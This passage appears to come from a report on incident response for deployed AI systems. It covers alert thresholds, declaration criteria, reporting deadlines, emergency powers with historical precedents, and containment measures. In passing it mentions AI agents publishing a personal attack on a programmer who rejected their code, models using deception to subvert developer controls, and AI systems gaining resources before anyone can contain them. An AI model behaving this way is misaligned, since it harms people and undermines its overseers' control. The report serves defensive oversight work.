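At 10:14 in the invented furniture-shop case, the duty responder suspected the refund agent and had already limited what it could do in the web chat. No single state on Ericsson's ladder describes this. "Monitored" would record the suspicion but leave the agent with all its powers. "Restricted" would limit it, but under the normal rules it would also imply that the agent had spent at least a day as Monitored.

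Adding a state called "suspected and restricted" would not solve the same problem after a declaration, when harm may continue before anyone has applied a restriction. A single list would need up to 18 names to combine the six incident states with three levels of restriction (none, limited use and a full stop).

A state model can have several dimensions and still fail to separate suspicion from restriction. The Agent Status Protocol has five, but it puts "under-review" and "sandboxed" in the same one, so an agent cannot be both. One case in the protocol shows why suspicion and restriction should be separate. If a monitor fails, Gosmar and colleagues suggest sandboxing the agents it was watching until the monitor works again, even though nobody suspects those agents of anything.

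Restrictions and knowledge also change at different times. The refund incident became "contained" 19 minutes after the agent had lost its payment credential.

As with the six flags, the drawback of extra dimensions is that they multiply the possible combinations. The protocol has only 48 state names, but an agent with one task in one conversation could in principle be in any of 60,480 combinations of them. Most need no special rule. For example, nobody's powers depend on whether an agent is idle and waiting to speak. But some combinations are contradictory, as a supervisor may report an agent as crashed while the agent's last health report still reads "healthy".

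For incident response, the state of the incident and the restriction in force because of it are enough to decide what a system may do. The table below is a synthesis and does not appear in any of these papers.

| Incident state | No restriction | Limited use | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected | Allowed | Allowed as a provisional hold | Allowed as a provisional hold |
| Declared | Allowed only until containment begins | Allowed | Allowed |
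| Contained | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Recovery candidate | Not allowed | Allowed for tests | Allowed between tests |
| Restored | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Decommissioned | Not allowed | Not allowed | Required |

Twelve of the 18 combinations remain, few enough to fit on one page of instructions. Other information, such as the agent's health, can stay in the record as facts.

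The second field makes new mistakes possible. A responder may update the incident's state but forget to update the restriction, or may record a full stop that never took effect. Software can reject the six forbidden combinations, but it can detect a stop that never took effect only by checking the agent's actual permissions. A company with one chatbot and one engineer might reasonably keep a single state and write the restriction beside it in plain words. With dozens of agents and several people on duty, the restriction needs its own field so that software can enforce it and the next person on shift can find it.

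## When should an alert become a declared incident?

In the invented furniture shop, the duty responder imposed a hold four minutes after the alert, and the incident lead declared an incident 18 minutes later. The declaration needed more evidence because a mistake would have had more serious consequences. The hold was minor and temporary, while a declaration calls in more people, activates emergency powers and may affect a legal deadline.

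### How much one alert proves

Suppose an operator runs 1,000,000 sessions of an AI system and 10 of them are real incidents. Its detector catches 95% of the incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean sessions. On average, it will raise 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 0.94% of alerts are real. Because clean sessions outnumber incidents by about 100,000 to one, even a 0.1% error rate produces far more false alerts than true ones.

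At ten minutes each, 1,010 alerts take 168 hours to read. If the million sessions are one day's traffic, the operator needs 21 people on eight-hour shifts to find nine or ten incidents.

The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes. The last column gives the ratio of harm averted to loss caused above which a restriction is worthwhile, using a rule derived below.

| Situation | Alerts left | Share that are real | Harm averted must exceed cost by |
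|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as described | 1,010 | 0.94% | 105 times |
| Detector catches every incident | 1,010 | 0.99% | 100 times |
| Detector makes a tenth as many false alarms | 110 | 8.7% | 11 times |
| A person checks each alert from the original detector | 59 | 14.6% | 6 times |
| 1,000 real incidents per million sessions | 1,949 | 48.7% | 1.1 times |

Cutting false alarms raises the value of an alert a great deal, while catching every incident barely changes it. The fourth row assumes that the person recognises 90% of the real incidents, mistakes 5% of the false alarms for real ones, and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the detector's. A second classifier built on the same model might make the same mistake on the same sentence, in which case two alerts would be little stronger evidence than one.

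The last row could describe a week in which attackers are targeting the system. In that week, an alert from the same detector is correct about half the time. A fixed rule such as "declare after five alerts" would therefore declare incidents too readily in a quiet week and too slowly during an attack.

### When suspicion justifies a restriction

Let *p* be the probability that an incident is real, *C* the cost of restricting a healthy system, and *L* the harm that the restriction averts if the incident is real. Restricting the system wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p* and saves *L* with probability *p*. It is worthwhile on average when

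*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

With one unchecked alert from the original detector, *L* must be more than about 105 times *C*. Having a person review one payment for £2 is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss above about £210. A £5,000 shutdown would have to prevent a loss of more than £526,000. For most systems, a single alert can therefore justify a small provisional hold but not a full shutdown.

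*L* covers only the harm that the restriction would prevent during the investigation. The refund agent overpaid customers by £4,095 in 115 minutes, or about £2,100 an hour at an even rate. If holding refunds on both channels for an hour had cost the shop £200 in staff time and customer annoyance, the hold would have been justified at any probability above about 9%. The probability was far higher than that once the responder had read three conversations with wrong refunds.

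In the first minutes of an incident, nobody has a good estimate of *L*. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) suggests using the worst case that the first reports support. It borrows an argument from environmental economics that when the consequences are uncertain and the damage may be permanent, it is valuable to keep options open until more is known. A responder who lowers the severity too early gives up those options. The paper expresses permanence as a number *D* between 0 (everything can be recovered) and 1 (nothing can), and bases the first decision on the highest plausible *D*.

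The weakness of this approach is that almost any alert has a dreadful worst case, so a responder could use it to justify restricting everything. The same reasoning can count against a restriction, since switching off a system that helps a hospital sort emergency patients may do permanent harm too. The argument is sound for short holds that are easy to reverse, and for worst cases that the evidence points to.

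### Criteria that people have written down

A responder cannot estimate probabilities from scratch for every alert, so organisations write criteria in advance. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template that other public agencies can adapt, lists six kinds of event that staff must report to the head of the response team:

- declining accuracy;
- findings or suspicions of algorithmic bias;
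- failed human oversight;
- a system that has stopped working;
- suspected or demonstrated harm to someone's livelihood;
- the agency's confidential data in the training set of a public AI model.

The threshold for declaring an incident is low. Even a minor, easily remedied expense counts as harm, and the team should err on the side of finding harm wherever there is a plausible argument for it. Staff start gathering data as soon as they suspect an incident, before anyone declares one.

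The plan is less clear about when to declare an incident. One passage leaves the team lead to judge whether a reported event is serious enough for a response, while another defines an incident as anything that meets at least one of the six conditions. Under the second passage, any fall in accuracy is an incident, because the plan gives no figure for how large the fall must be. An agency that adopts the template should either leave the decision to the team lead or add numerical thresholds.

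Near misses also count as incidents, but only if something unrelated to safety prevented the harm. If a filter designed to stop wrong payments stops one, the plan does not count it as a "near harm". This rule keeps routine blocks out of the incident log, but it would also leave out a block that reveals a new kind of attack.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model. The case is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens one of those claims is an incident. Suppose the case claims that the model cannot help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and the developer finds it guiding a non-expert through an attack on an electricity substation. This is an incident even if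 the power supply isn't interrupted, because it shows that the claim is false.

This has an advantage over a test such as "could plausibly lead to serious harm", because the developer does much of the thinking before the emergency. Ortega also has precedents for counting events that harmed nobody. In 2024 a US nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no prospect of a meltdown.

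But "weakens" is a very low standard. Each of the 1,010 alerts makes an incident slightly more likely, and so slightly weakens the claim that the system is safe. Read literally, the definition would make all of them reportable. Ortega leaves the standard of evidence for later work. He acknowledges that developers could reduce their reporting by making fewer claims, and suggests that a government body could prevent this by reviewing each case before release. The definition would work better as a criterion for declaring an incident if it required evidence strong enough that the developer could no longer honestly make the claim.

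### An international flowchart and its ten tests

Gomez and colleagues address a later decision, whether an incident needs an international response. Their flowchart is still useful here because they tried it on documented cases. It has eight criteria and three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. This "alert" is a decision, unlike an alert from a monitor.

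| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | No: discard |
| 2 | Is the system within scope? | No: discard |
| 3 | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or did the developer lose control? | Yes: escalate |
| 4 | Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Yes: assess them together |
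| 5 | Has it caused severe or catastrophic harm of a recognised kind? | Yes: escalate |
| 6 | Does stopping its spread require other countries? | Yes: escalate |
| 7 | Does permanent harm in one country affect others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8 | Was it a serious near miss that could happen elsewhere? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

Of the ten test incidents, five escalated: a state-backed hacking campaign, mass production of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and the poisoning of training data with propaganda. Two led to an alert: an exposed database on a platform for agents, and an agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The flowchart discarded the remaining three.

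One case was the reported use of AI to select military targets in Gaza. Gomez and colleagues estimate that it is the most severe in the set, but the flowchart removes it at criterion 2. They propose no exclusions of their own and defer to existing legal exemptions for military systems. They suggest a route for referring such cases elsewhere so that there is at least a record of them.

In the second case, Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and no public evidence showed whether the suspect had used AI. The flowchart discards the case at criterion 1, although it would escalate the case immediately if AI had helped to make the poison. Gomez and colleagues ask whether the flowchart needs a "hold for investigation" status. It does, and the "suspected" status in an operator's record already serves this purpose. Uncertainty about the cause is a reason to investigate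 further, and without a status for it, people must either overreact or forget the case.

The third case shows the risk of a high threshold. OpenAI closed an account for violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flowchart discards the incident because the AI system was a possible source of warning, not a cause. Nobody can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. But closing an account and warning an outside authority are separate decisions, so responders who close an account should still consider whether to give a warning.

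The flowchart also worked poorly for harm spread across many people. At its peak, the image generator Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Each might score only 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, and even together they did not reach level 4 in any single category. The psychological harm case had the same problem. Gomez and colleagues, who designed the flowchart, call the severity criterion "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. They also explain the psychological harm case's escalation inconsistently, attributing it to the severity threshold in one passage and to its spread across borders in another. Responders under pressure are likely to apply the flowchart inconsistently too.

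For harm that never stops entirely, Gomez and colleagues recommend watching for an abnormal change in its rate. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. At that rate, a service with a million weekly users would have about 700 such users a week. If the cases were independent, the count would usually vary by about 26 either way by chance, so a week with 800 would justify declaring an incident. This method can't be used to judge whether 700 was acceptable in the first place, and Gomez and colleagues warn that developers now set such baselines for themselves.

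These tests provide little evidence about false alarms. Gomez and colleagues chose ten cases that were already notable, and they did not run harmless events through the flowchart to see how many would escalate. When real incidents are as rare as in the example above, an operator would want that number most.

There is even less agreement about the most extreme cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Criterion 3 of the flowchart now proposes one, under which any loss of developer control escalates without proof of harm. Somebody still has to decide what counts as losing control. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise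 them regularly.

### What starts the legal clock

A company may also have to report an incident to a government before its own investigation is finished. The event that starts the reporting period matters as much as the length of the deadline. A company can gain time by investigating slowly if the period starts only when an incident is confirmed, but starting it at suspicion means regulators receive many reports of events that turn out not to be incidents.

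| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, as adopted in 2024 | Awareness of a serious incident; the report is due sooner once a link to the system is established or reasonably likely | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | High-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
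| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Awareness that the company's model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Companies that sign the voluntary code |
| California's SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Learning of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours | Large developers, from January 2027 |

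New York amended its act after the legislature passed it, so developers should take the exact trigger from the final text. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the EU's reporting duty. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III of the EU AI Act and from 2 August 2028 to those under Article 6(1) and Annex I.

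The Act sets different standards of proof for deaths and other serious incidents. When a person has died, a provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. For other serious incidents, it must report once a causal link is reasonably likely. No provider may wait for certainty, since the outer deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident. Ortega's proposal sets a stricter limit of 24 hours, but that limit also runs from the discovery of an incident, not from the first suspicion.

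None of these clocks starts when a company declares an incident internally. A company that became aware of a serious incident at 10:14 gets no extra time by waiting until 16:00 to declare it, and a regulator might treat the "suspected" entry as evidence of when awareness began. The record should therefore show when each person learned each fact. However, a responder who is worried about the deadline may prefer not to open a record at all. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to report them.

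The legal definitions are also too narrow to serve as a company's own criteria for declaring an incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to actual harm. The law's only trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. California's catastrophic-risk thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a breach that distresses 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's rules for financial firms set lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. An operator could use the same kinds of thresholds, with figures suited to its own size.

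### Declaring too late and too often

Delay in declaring an incident does more harm when a system works quickly. At Grok's peak rate, waiting three hours to declare would have allowed about 20,000 more images. Somani and colleagues warn of a worse possibility: before anyone detects the danger, an AI system could gain control of so many resources that containment no longer works.

Declaring too many incidents does a different kind of harm. If each declaration took two hours of staff time, declaring an incident for each of the 1,010 alerts would take 2,020 hours, and only about ten of the alerts would be real incidents. People would soon stop answering the calls. Regulators face the same problem, and Ortega wants clear definitions partly so that an agency does not spend time on false reports.

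One reply is to make declaring an incident take little work. One named person should be able to declare it without a committee and close it as a false alarm without blame. The rule for restrictions applies here as well, with *C* as the hours of work lost to an unnecessary declaration. After a human check has raised the probability of a real incident to 14.6%, a declaration that takes two hours of work makes sense if it would save at least about 12 hours in a real incident. If every declaration took 80 hours of the full team's work, it would have to save about 470. Making declarations this easy is safe only if they grant limited powers, since otherwise one tired person could stop an important service on weak evidence.

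Severity levels help limit the work that declaring an incident creates. The City of San José's plan has three. The lowest covers small, sporadic errors and needs no special meeting, while the highest can involve elected officials, lawyers and the press office. A team may pick the lowest level to avoid a fuss and never revise it, so the plan lists conditions that raise an incident's level, such as an effect on somebody's livelihood. Teams can still underrate an incident when the criteria use terms like "moderate harm", and a threshold based on the number of people affected would make that harder.

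The plan sets no limit on how long a suspicion may last. A deadline would keep an alert from sitting in a queue while each person assumes that someone else is reading it. At the deadline, the responder would have to declare an incident, close the record with a harmless explanation, or extend the deadline once, with a colleague's agreement and a note of what evidence is missing. The deadline might be an hour for an agent that can spend money and several days for a complaint about bias in hiring. If the evidence is still evenly balanced when time runs out and the possible harm is permanent, the lead should declare an incident at the lowest level.

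People working to deadlines may be tempted to close records just to clear the queue. A manager can have someone reread a sample of closed records, which will reveal careless work but probably not a rare mistake. If 1,000 closed records include one real incident, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it.

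## What powers should a declaration give, and when should they end?

In the furniture shop, the incident lead withdrew the refund agent's payment credential four minutes after declaring an incident, without asking the service owner. The shop's rules would normally forbid this. A declaration suspends some of those rules, so it has to specify which ones, for whom and for how long.

### Five powers and their misuses

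The table below is a synthesis. It lists the emergency powers that an operator of an AI system is most likely to need.

| Power | Why responders need it | How somebody could misuse it | A useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a service | Harm continues while the system runs | A manager shuts down a rival team's product | Only systems named in the incident record |
| Revoke credentials | An agent can keep acting through its accounts | An executive locks out a colleague who has found something embarrassing | Only credentials that the affected system uses |
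| Read restricted logs | Customers' conversations may show the cause | An employee looks up a former partner or a critic | Named readers, with every search recorded |
| Bypass release approval | An urgent filter cannot wait for the weekly review | A team ships a feature that reviewers had rejected | Only changes that reduce what the system can do |
| Order staff onto the response | Few people know how the system works | A manager strips a disliked project of its engineers | A maximum shift and an end date |

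Stopping and revoking can usually be reversed within minutes. Reading cannot, because nobody can unread a customer's conversation about an illness.

US emergency law also relies on lists written in advance. The National Academies' *Emergency Declarations and Federal Frameworks* explains that a declaration mainly activates authority that a legislature has already delegated to particular officials. Legislatures delegate in advance because they cannot act quickly enough during a disaster. Once the declaration is in force, officials may spend money, suspend regulations or issue restrictions without waiting for a vote.

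Some of these grants are broad. California's governor receives "complete authority over all agencies of the state government". An Oregon public health statute instead names particular powers, such as closing facilities and controlling movement in a threatened area, and limits them to 28 days. Broad wording can fail during an emergency. In 2020, Michigan's governor extended her pandemic orders under a statute that let her take reasonable measures to protect life and property, but the state's supreme court ruled that the statute delegated too much power. A company faces a smaller version of this problem when a database administrator refuses an unusual order during an incident because the policy doesn't mention it.

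A company also has fewer powers to delegate than a legislature. It can suspend its own approval rules, but privacy law, employment contracts and promises to customers stay in force. If responders will need to read customers' conversations or call employees in at night, the company has to establish the legal basis before any incident.

### Should the person who declares also hold the powers?

*Constitutional Designs of Emergency Provisions*, a 2014 law journal article, sets out four questions about emergency powers: who may declare an emergency, what powers follow and who uses them, who ends it, and who reviews the effects. It cites *The law of the exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004), whose typology draws on the Roman Republic, where one official declared the emergency and another held the powers.

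*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the Roman dictatorship. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the consuls, the two chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so he had a strong reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, and his term could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome named about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none stayed in office past his term.

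The Roman dictatorship's record is impressive, although *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* warns that the institution is "widely cited but ill understood". Ackerman does not want to copy it, because modern countries choose experienced leaders and he thinks it would be odd to replace them at the most difficult moment.

A Roman consul had a reason not to name a dictator needlessly, because doing so meant giving up power he valued. A manager woken at night may be glad to hand the problem to somebody else, and so would not resist a needless declaration. There is still a conflict of interest to prevent, so an engineer who wants to skip a release review should not be able to declare the emergency that lets him skip it.

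Under the six-state table, the incident lead can both declare an incident and use the resulting powers. This is reasonable for stopping a service and revoking credentials, since mistakes are visible and quick to undo. The other three powers should require approval from a second person outside the team that runs the system. In the furniture shop, the lead could still revoke the payment credential alone at 10:36, but she would need approval from a duty manager in another department before searching months of customers' conversations or releasing an unreviewed filter. A company too small to have such a manager could name a director or an outside adviser who can be reached by phone.

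### When the powers lapse

Ackerman wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and his main example of an emergency power is detention without the usual evidence. Terrorists can kill many people, he argues, but they cannot replace the government of an established democracy. The danger is therefore less that the government will be too weak in the short run than that it will be too strong in the long run. He proposes that emergency powers lapse unless the legislature renews them by growing majorities:

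| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two if the legislature is not in session | None; the executive acts alone |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each later period | 80% |

As the majority required to renew the emergency rises, a smaller minority can end it. Politicians who supported the emergency at first can oppose a later renewal without looking weak. The executive knows it will need broad support later, so it has a reason to use the powers with restraint.

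An end date does little to limit an emergency if renewal is routine. Under Israeli law an emergency lasts no more than a year, but a simple majority can renew it indefinitely, and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in an official state of emergency since its creation. A US national emergency also lasts a year and can be renewed. The US declaration that permits emergency use of unapproved medical products continues until the health secretary ends it. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, has proposed that national emergencies expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them.

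Governments can also keep the powers after the emergency has formally ended. *Permanent Emergency*, an article on constitutional design, describes how the French parliament turned several emergency measures, including restrictions on movement without a warrant, into permanent law in 2017, just before they were due to expire. The company equivalent is a shortcut around release review that engineers adopt during an incident and keep using every week afterwards.

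Requiring a larger majority for each renewal would not work well inside a company. Ackerman relies on opposition parties, which gain from ending an abusive emergency, but managers who all answer to one chief executive may vote together however large a majority is required. Each renewal should instead require approval from someone more independent than the previous approver. A duty manager might approve the first renewal, someone outside the product's chain of command the second, and the board any that follow.

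A government may want to prolong an emergency because the emergency gives it power, but a company loses revenue for every hour that a service is stopped, so it is more likely to lift a restriction too early. The emergency powers should therefore lapse automatically, while the restrictions imposed under them stay in place.

In the refund case, the incident became "contained" at 10:55, and the lead could no longer revoke further credentials without approval. She would have regained that power if the incident had returned to "declared". The payment credential stayed revoked until 10:00 on Tuesday because nobody had shown before then that the agent was safe, and only a provisional hold lapses automatically.

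### How the World Health Organization starts and ends an emergency

The International Health Regulations are a working example of a system with expert advice, declaration, expiry and formal termination. They define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether one exists. Tractatenblad's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the amended text in the Dutch treaty series, lists five things he must consider: information from the affected countries, a standard decision instrument, the advice of an Emergency Committee of experts, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health and to international traffic.

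WHO can declare an emergency quickly, before it issues detailed advice. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda confirmed outbreaks of a form of Ebola on 15 May 2026, according to WHO (2026). The Director-General consulted both countries and declared an emergency in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a statement dated 17 May. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) gave countries temporary recommendations on 22 May.

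Those recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL 2024). The committee on Ebola met again on 18 August, and WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the Director-General kept the emergency in force and issued new recommendations on 24 August. Ending an emergency also takes a decision. The mpox emergency lasted just over a year, with a committee meeting every three months, until the Director-General accepted the committee's advice to end it (CIDRAP, *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*).

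The regulations set no time limit for standing recommendations, which cover long-term risks after the acute phase. ASIL notes that the Director-General chose the end dates himself for COVID-19 and mpox. A company would have the same gap if it put time limits on emergency powers but not on the special arrangements that replace them.

The WHO comparison is weakest on powers. WHO declares the emergency, but its recommendations are not binding, so national governments decide whether to close a border or a school. An incident lead's order takes effect immediately, and a mistaken one costs money or blocks customers. The lead also cannot wait five days for a committee.

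### What a declaration should contain

A declaration in the furniture shop could be a few lines long. It would cover the refund agent on web chat and telephone, and would let the incident lead stop either channel and revoke the agent's credentials. These powers would end on containment or at 14:32, four hours after the declaration, whichever came first.

To renew them, the lead would have to present evidence gathered since 10:32, such as a payment that left the shop at 14:20, rather than repeat the original alert. A lead who faces real, continuing harm could meet this test with little effort, and it would identify an incident that has stayed open only because nobody closed it.

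Each time someone uses a power, software should log the person, time and reason, and that person should not be able to edit the log. Within a week or two, a reviewer who neither declared the incident nor held the powers should compare the log with the declaration. The reviewer should check searches of customers' conversations most closely, because nobody else is likely to notice an improper one. The reviewer should also check whether people still use any emergency shortcuts in their everyday work.

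Ackerman argues that the state owes full financial compensation to innocent people detained in an emergency. An operator could similarly compensate customers who lose money when it stops a healthy service by mistake. That would be fair to them and would show managers how much false alarms cost. Penalising the responder for an honest mistake would be a poor substitute, because it would make colleagues hesitate at the next alert.

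One objection to formal emergency powers is that having them encourages people to use them. Ackerman takes this seriously, since officials may start calling middling crises emergencies once the powers exist. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) replied to him in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, criticizing all talk of leaving the US Constitution behind in times of peril. In a company, this objection is a reason to give responders more authority on ordinary days. If a duty responder may always impose a small hold, she has less need to declare an incident to get one. An operator can also count how many changes bypass release approval. If a third of them do, the ordinary review is probably too slow and needs fixing.

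### Why stopping should be easier than restarting

The shop's threshold for holding refunds was a probability of about 9% that something was wrong. This threshold equals *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of the hold and *L* is the loss it prevents.

The same rule applies to a restart. Let *q* be the probability that the fault is still there. Switching refunds back on saves *C* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*. It is worthwhile only when

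*qL* < (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as *q* < *C*/(*C* + *L*).

The shop should therefore resume refunds only when it is 91% sure that the fault has gone. Three bad conversations were enough to justify the hold, while the restart took 3,000 test conversations and a reviewer from finance. One responder can decide to hold refunds within minutes, but if she could also restart them alone, her guess would replace those tests.

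Changing a live system carries the same risk as restarting it, because a new prompt may leave the old fault in place or add another. The change can also destroy evidence. An emergency bypass of release approval should therefore cover a lower refund limit or an extra filter, but not a rewritten prompt, which belongs in a recovery candidate. Some changes are harder to classify. For example, a filter that blocks the word "refund" reduces what the agent can do, but it also stops customers from reporting that they were overcharged.

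The asymmetry reverses when *C* is larger than *L*, as it may be for a hospital system that sorts emergency patients. A responder would need to be fairly sure of a fault before switching the system off, but should be able to change easily to a prepared fallback, such as nurses sorting patients by hand.

### When there is no time for a second person

Separating the powers costs time. At £2,100 an hour, a ten-minute wait for a duty manager would have cost the furniture shop another £350.

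People make the same complaint about constitutional checks, arguing that only an unconstrained executive can move fast enough in a crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021) questions that theory with evidence from the 2020 pandemic. But governments had days or weeks to consult a legislature, while an operator may have minutes, so even strong evidence from the pandemic would have little bearing on an incident such as an agent emptying a bank account.

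It is better to give the approval beforehand. If the company has already agreed that the duty responder may impose a hold and that the incident lead may stop a service or revoke a credential, neither has to call anyone for permission. A reviewer examines the decision afterwards, and someone reverses it if it was wrong. The powers that still need a second person are seldom urgent to the minute, because reading old conversations and moving staff rarely stop harm.

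Approving shutdowns in advance fails when a shutdown has permanent effects, even if the system can be turned back on. Restarting a hospital system does not help a patient who waited too long. Advance approval also fails when harm happens faster than anyone can respond, so an agent that can send a thousand payments in a second needs a spending limit that is always in force. Attackers can also exploit advance approval by forging alerts until a responder shuts down a healthy service.

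Some incidents will call for an action that nobody approved in advance. Ackerman discusses a suggestion by the law professors Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet that officials should then openly break the law and let the public decide later whether to ratify their actions. He rejects it because lawlessness may escalate in a panic. A narrow version is more defensible in a company. An engineer could take any reversible step that reduces what a system can do, if she reports it within an hour and a reviewer then approves or undoes it. The rule would not cover deleting data or reading private messages.

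Review after the event does little good if it becomes a formality. France's highest administrative court held that judges should apply the strictest scrutiny to emergency measures, but according to *Permanent Emergency*, courts often applied a lower standard to nearly half of them. A company can expect its reviews to become less strict in the same way when the reviewer is a busy colleague of the person under review. Having an outsider reread a few cases each year would help.

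### What can governments do about a deployed model?

Most AI laws give governments information about incidents before giving them any power to stop a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents.

The European Commission can go further under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which allows it to request that a provider of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many different tasks, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does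 not have to declare an emergency first, and Article 93 sets no expiry date for restrictions. Because the Commission acts through the provider, it cannot shut down a model itself, and a recall is unlikely to reach copies that people have already downloaded.

China has included AI in its general emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines that a national standards committee issued that September divide generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and set out how providers should prepare and respond. Zhang and colleagues consider the preparation underdeveloped. They want regulators to make developers commit in advance to specific safety measures that would take effect once a model reaches a defined level of dangerous capability. This resembles the American practice of delegating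 powers in advance, except that a test result would trigger the measures instead of an official's declaration.

An earlier American proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), called for a federal AI emergency unit, triggers agreed in advance, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibility among agencies. Most of its recommendations concern detection and planning. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) asked what governments would need to halt AI training or use altogether. They judge that inspecting data centres poses no technological obstacle, but that controls built into the chips still lack working prototypes. Governments with legal authority to order a halt could therefore enforce it only if they knew where the chips were and what they were running. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge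 that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

That expansion makes the Roman and American precedents more relevant to governments than to companies. A government loses no sales when it orders a model off the market, and it might gain from suppressing one whose output criticises it. The body that declares an AI emergency should therefore be separate from the agency that issues the orders, and the orders, unlike a company's own restrictions, should expire unless renewed. If an order expired while the fault remained, the operator's incident record would still bar the system from normal use. This protection works only if the operator keeps an honest record, and the government may have issued the order because it doubted that the operator would.

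## How is a deployed AI system contained, and why is repair a separate step?

Containment stops harm from continuing or spreading, while repair removes its cause. Operators can often stop the harm hours before they know what caused it. In the furniture shop, for example, the incident lead contained the refund agent 23 minutes after declaring an incident, but the shop had no proven repair until the next morning. However, some researchers have built software that detects an incident, stops it, cleans up and writes a rule to prevent a repeat, usually within about two minutes. Their results are good enough that keeping containment and repair separate needs justification.

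### From one blocked user to a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists what a developer can do about a dangerous model that the public is already using. Most safety work at the time concerned testing before release. The paper focuses on catastrophic risks, but most of its measures also suit ordinary faults. The groups and examples in the table below come from the paper, and the last column is this report's inference from them.

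| Restriction | Examples | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block a person or group; admit only approved customers | Normal service for everybody else |
| On frequency | Cap the prompts per hour or the number of applications built on the model | Every function, more slowly |
| On capabilities | Filter outputs; reset long sessions; stop customers from training the model further | Functions that do not need the blocked capability |
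| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications; take away tools such as web browsing | Low-risk uses |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; cut the power to its servers | Nothing |

In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users discover that agents built on the model can now run without interruption. Somebody uses such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding other restrictions.

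A limit like this slows the attackers but may not stop them. Under the strict definition of "contained", the incident would stay "declared" unless the lower speed made the campaign unworkable. Frequency limits are therefore most useful in the first minutes, when they reduce the harm while responders prepare a more precise measure.

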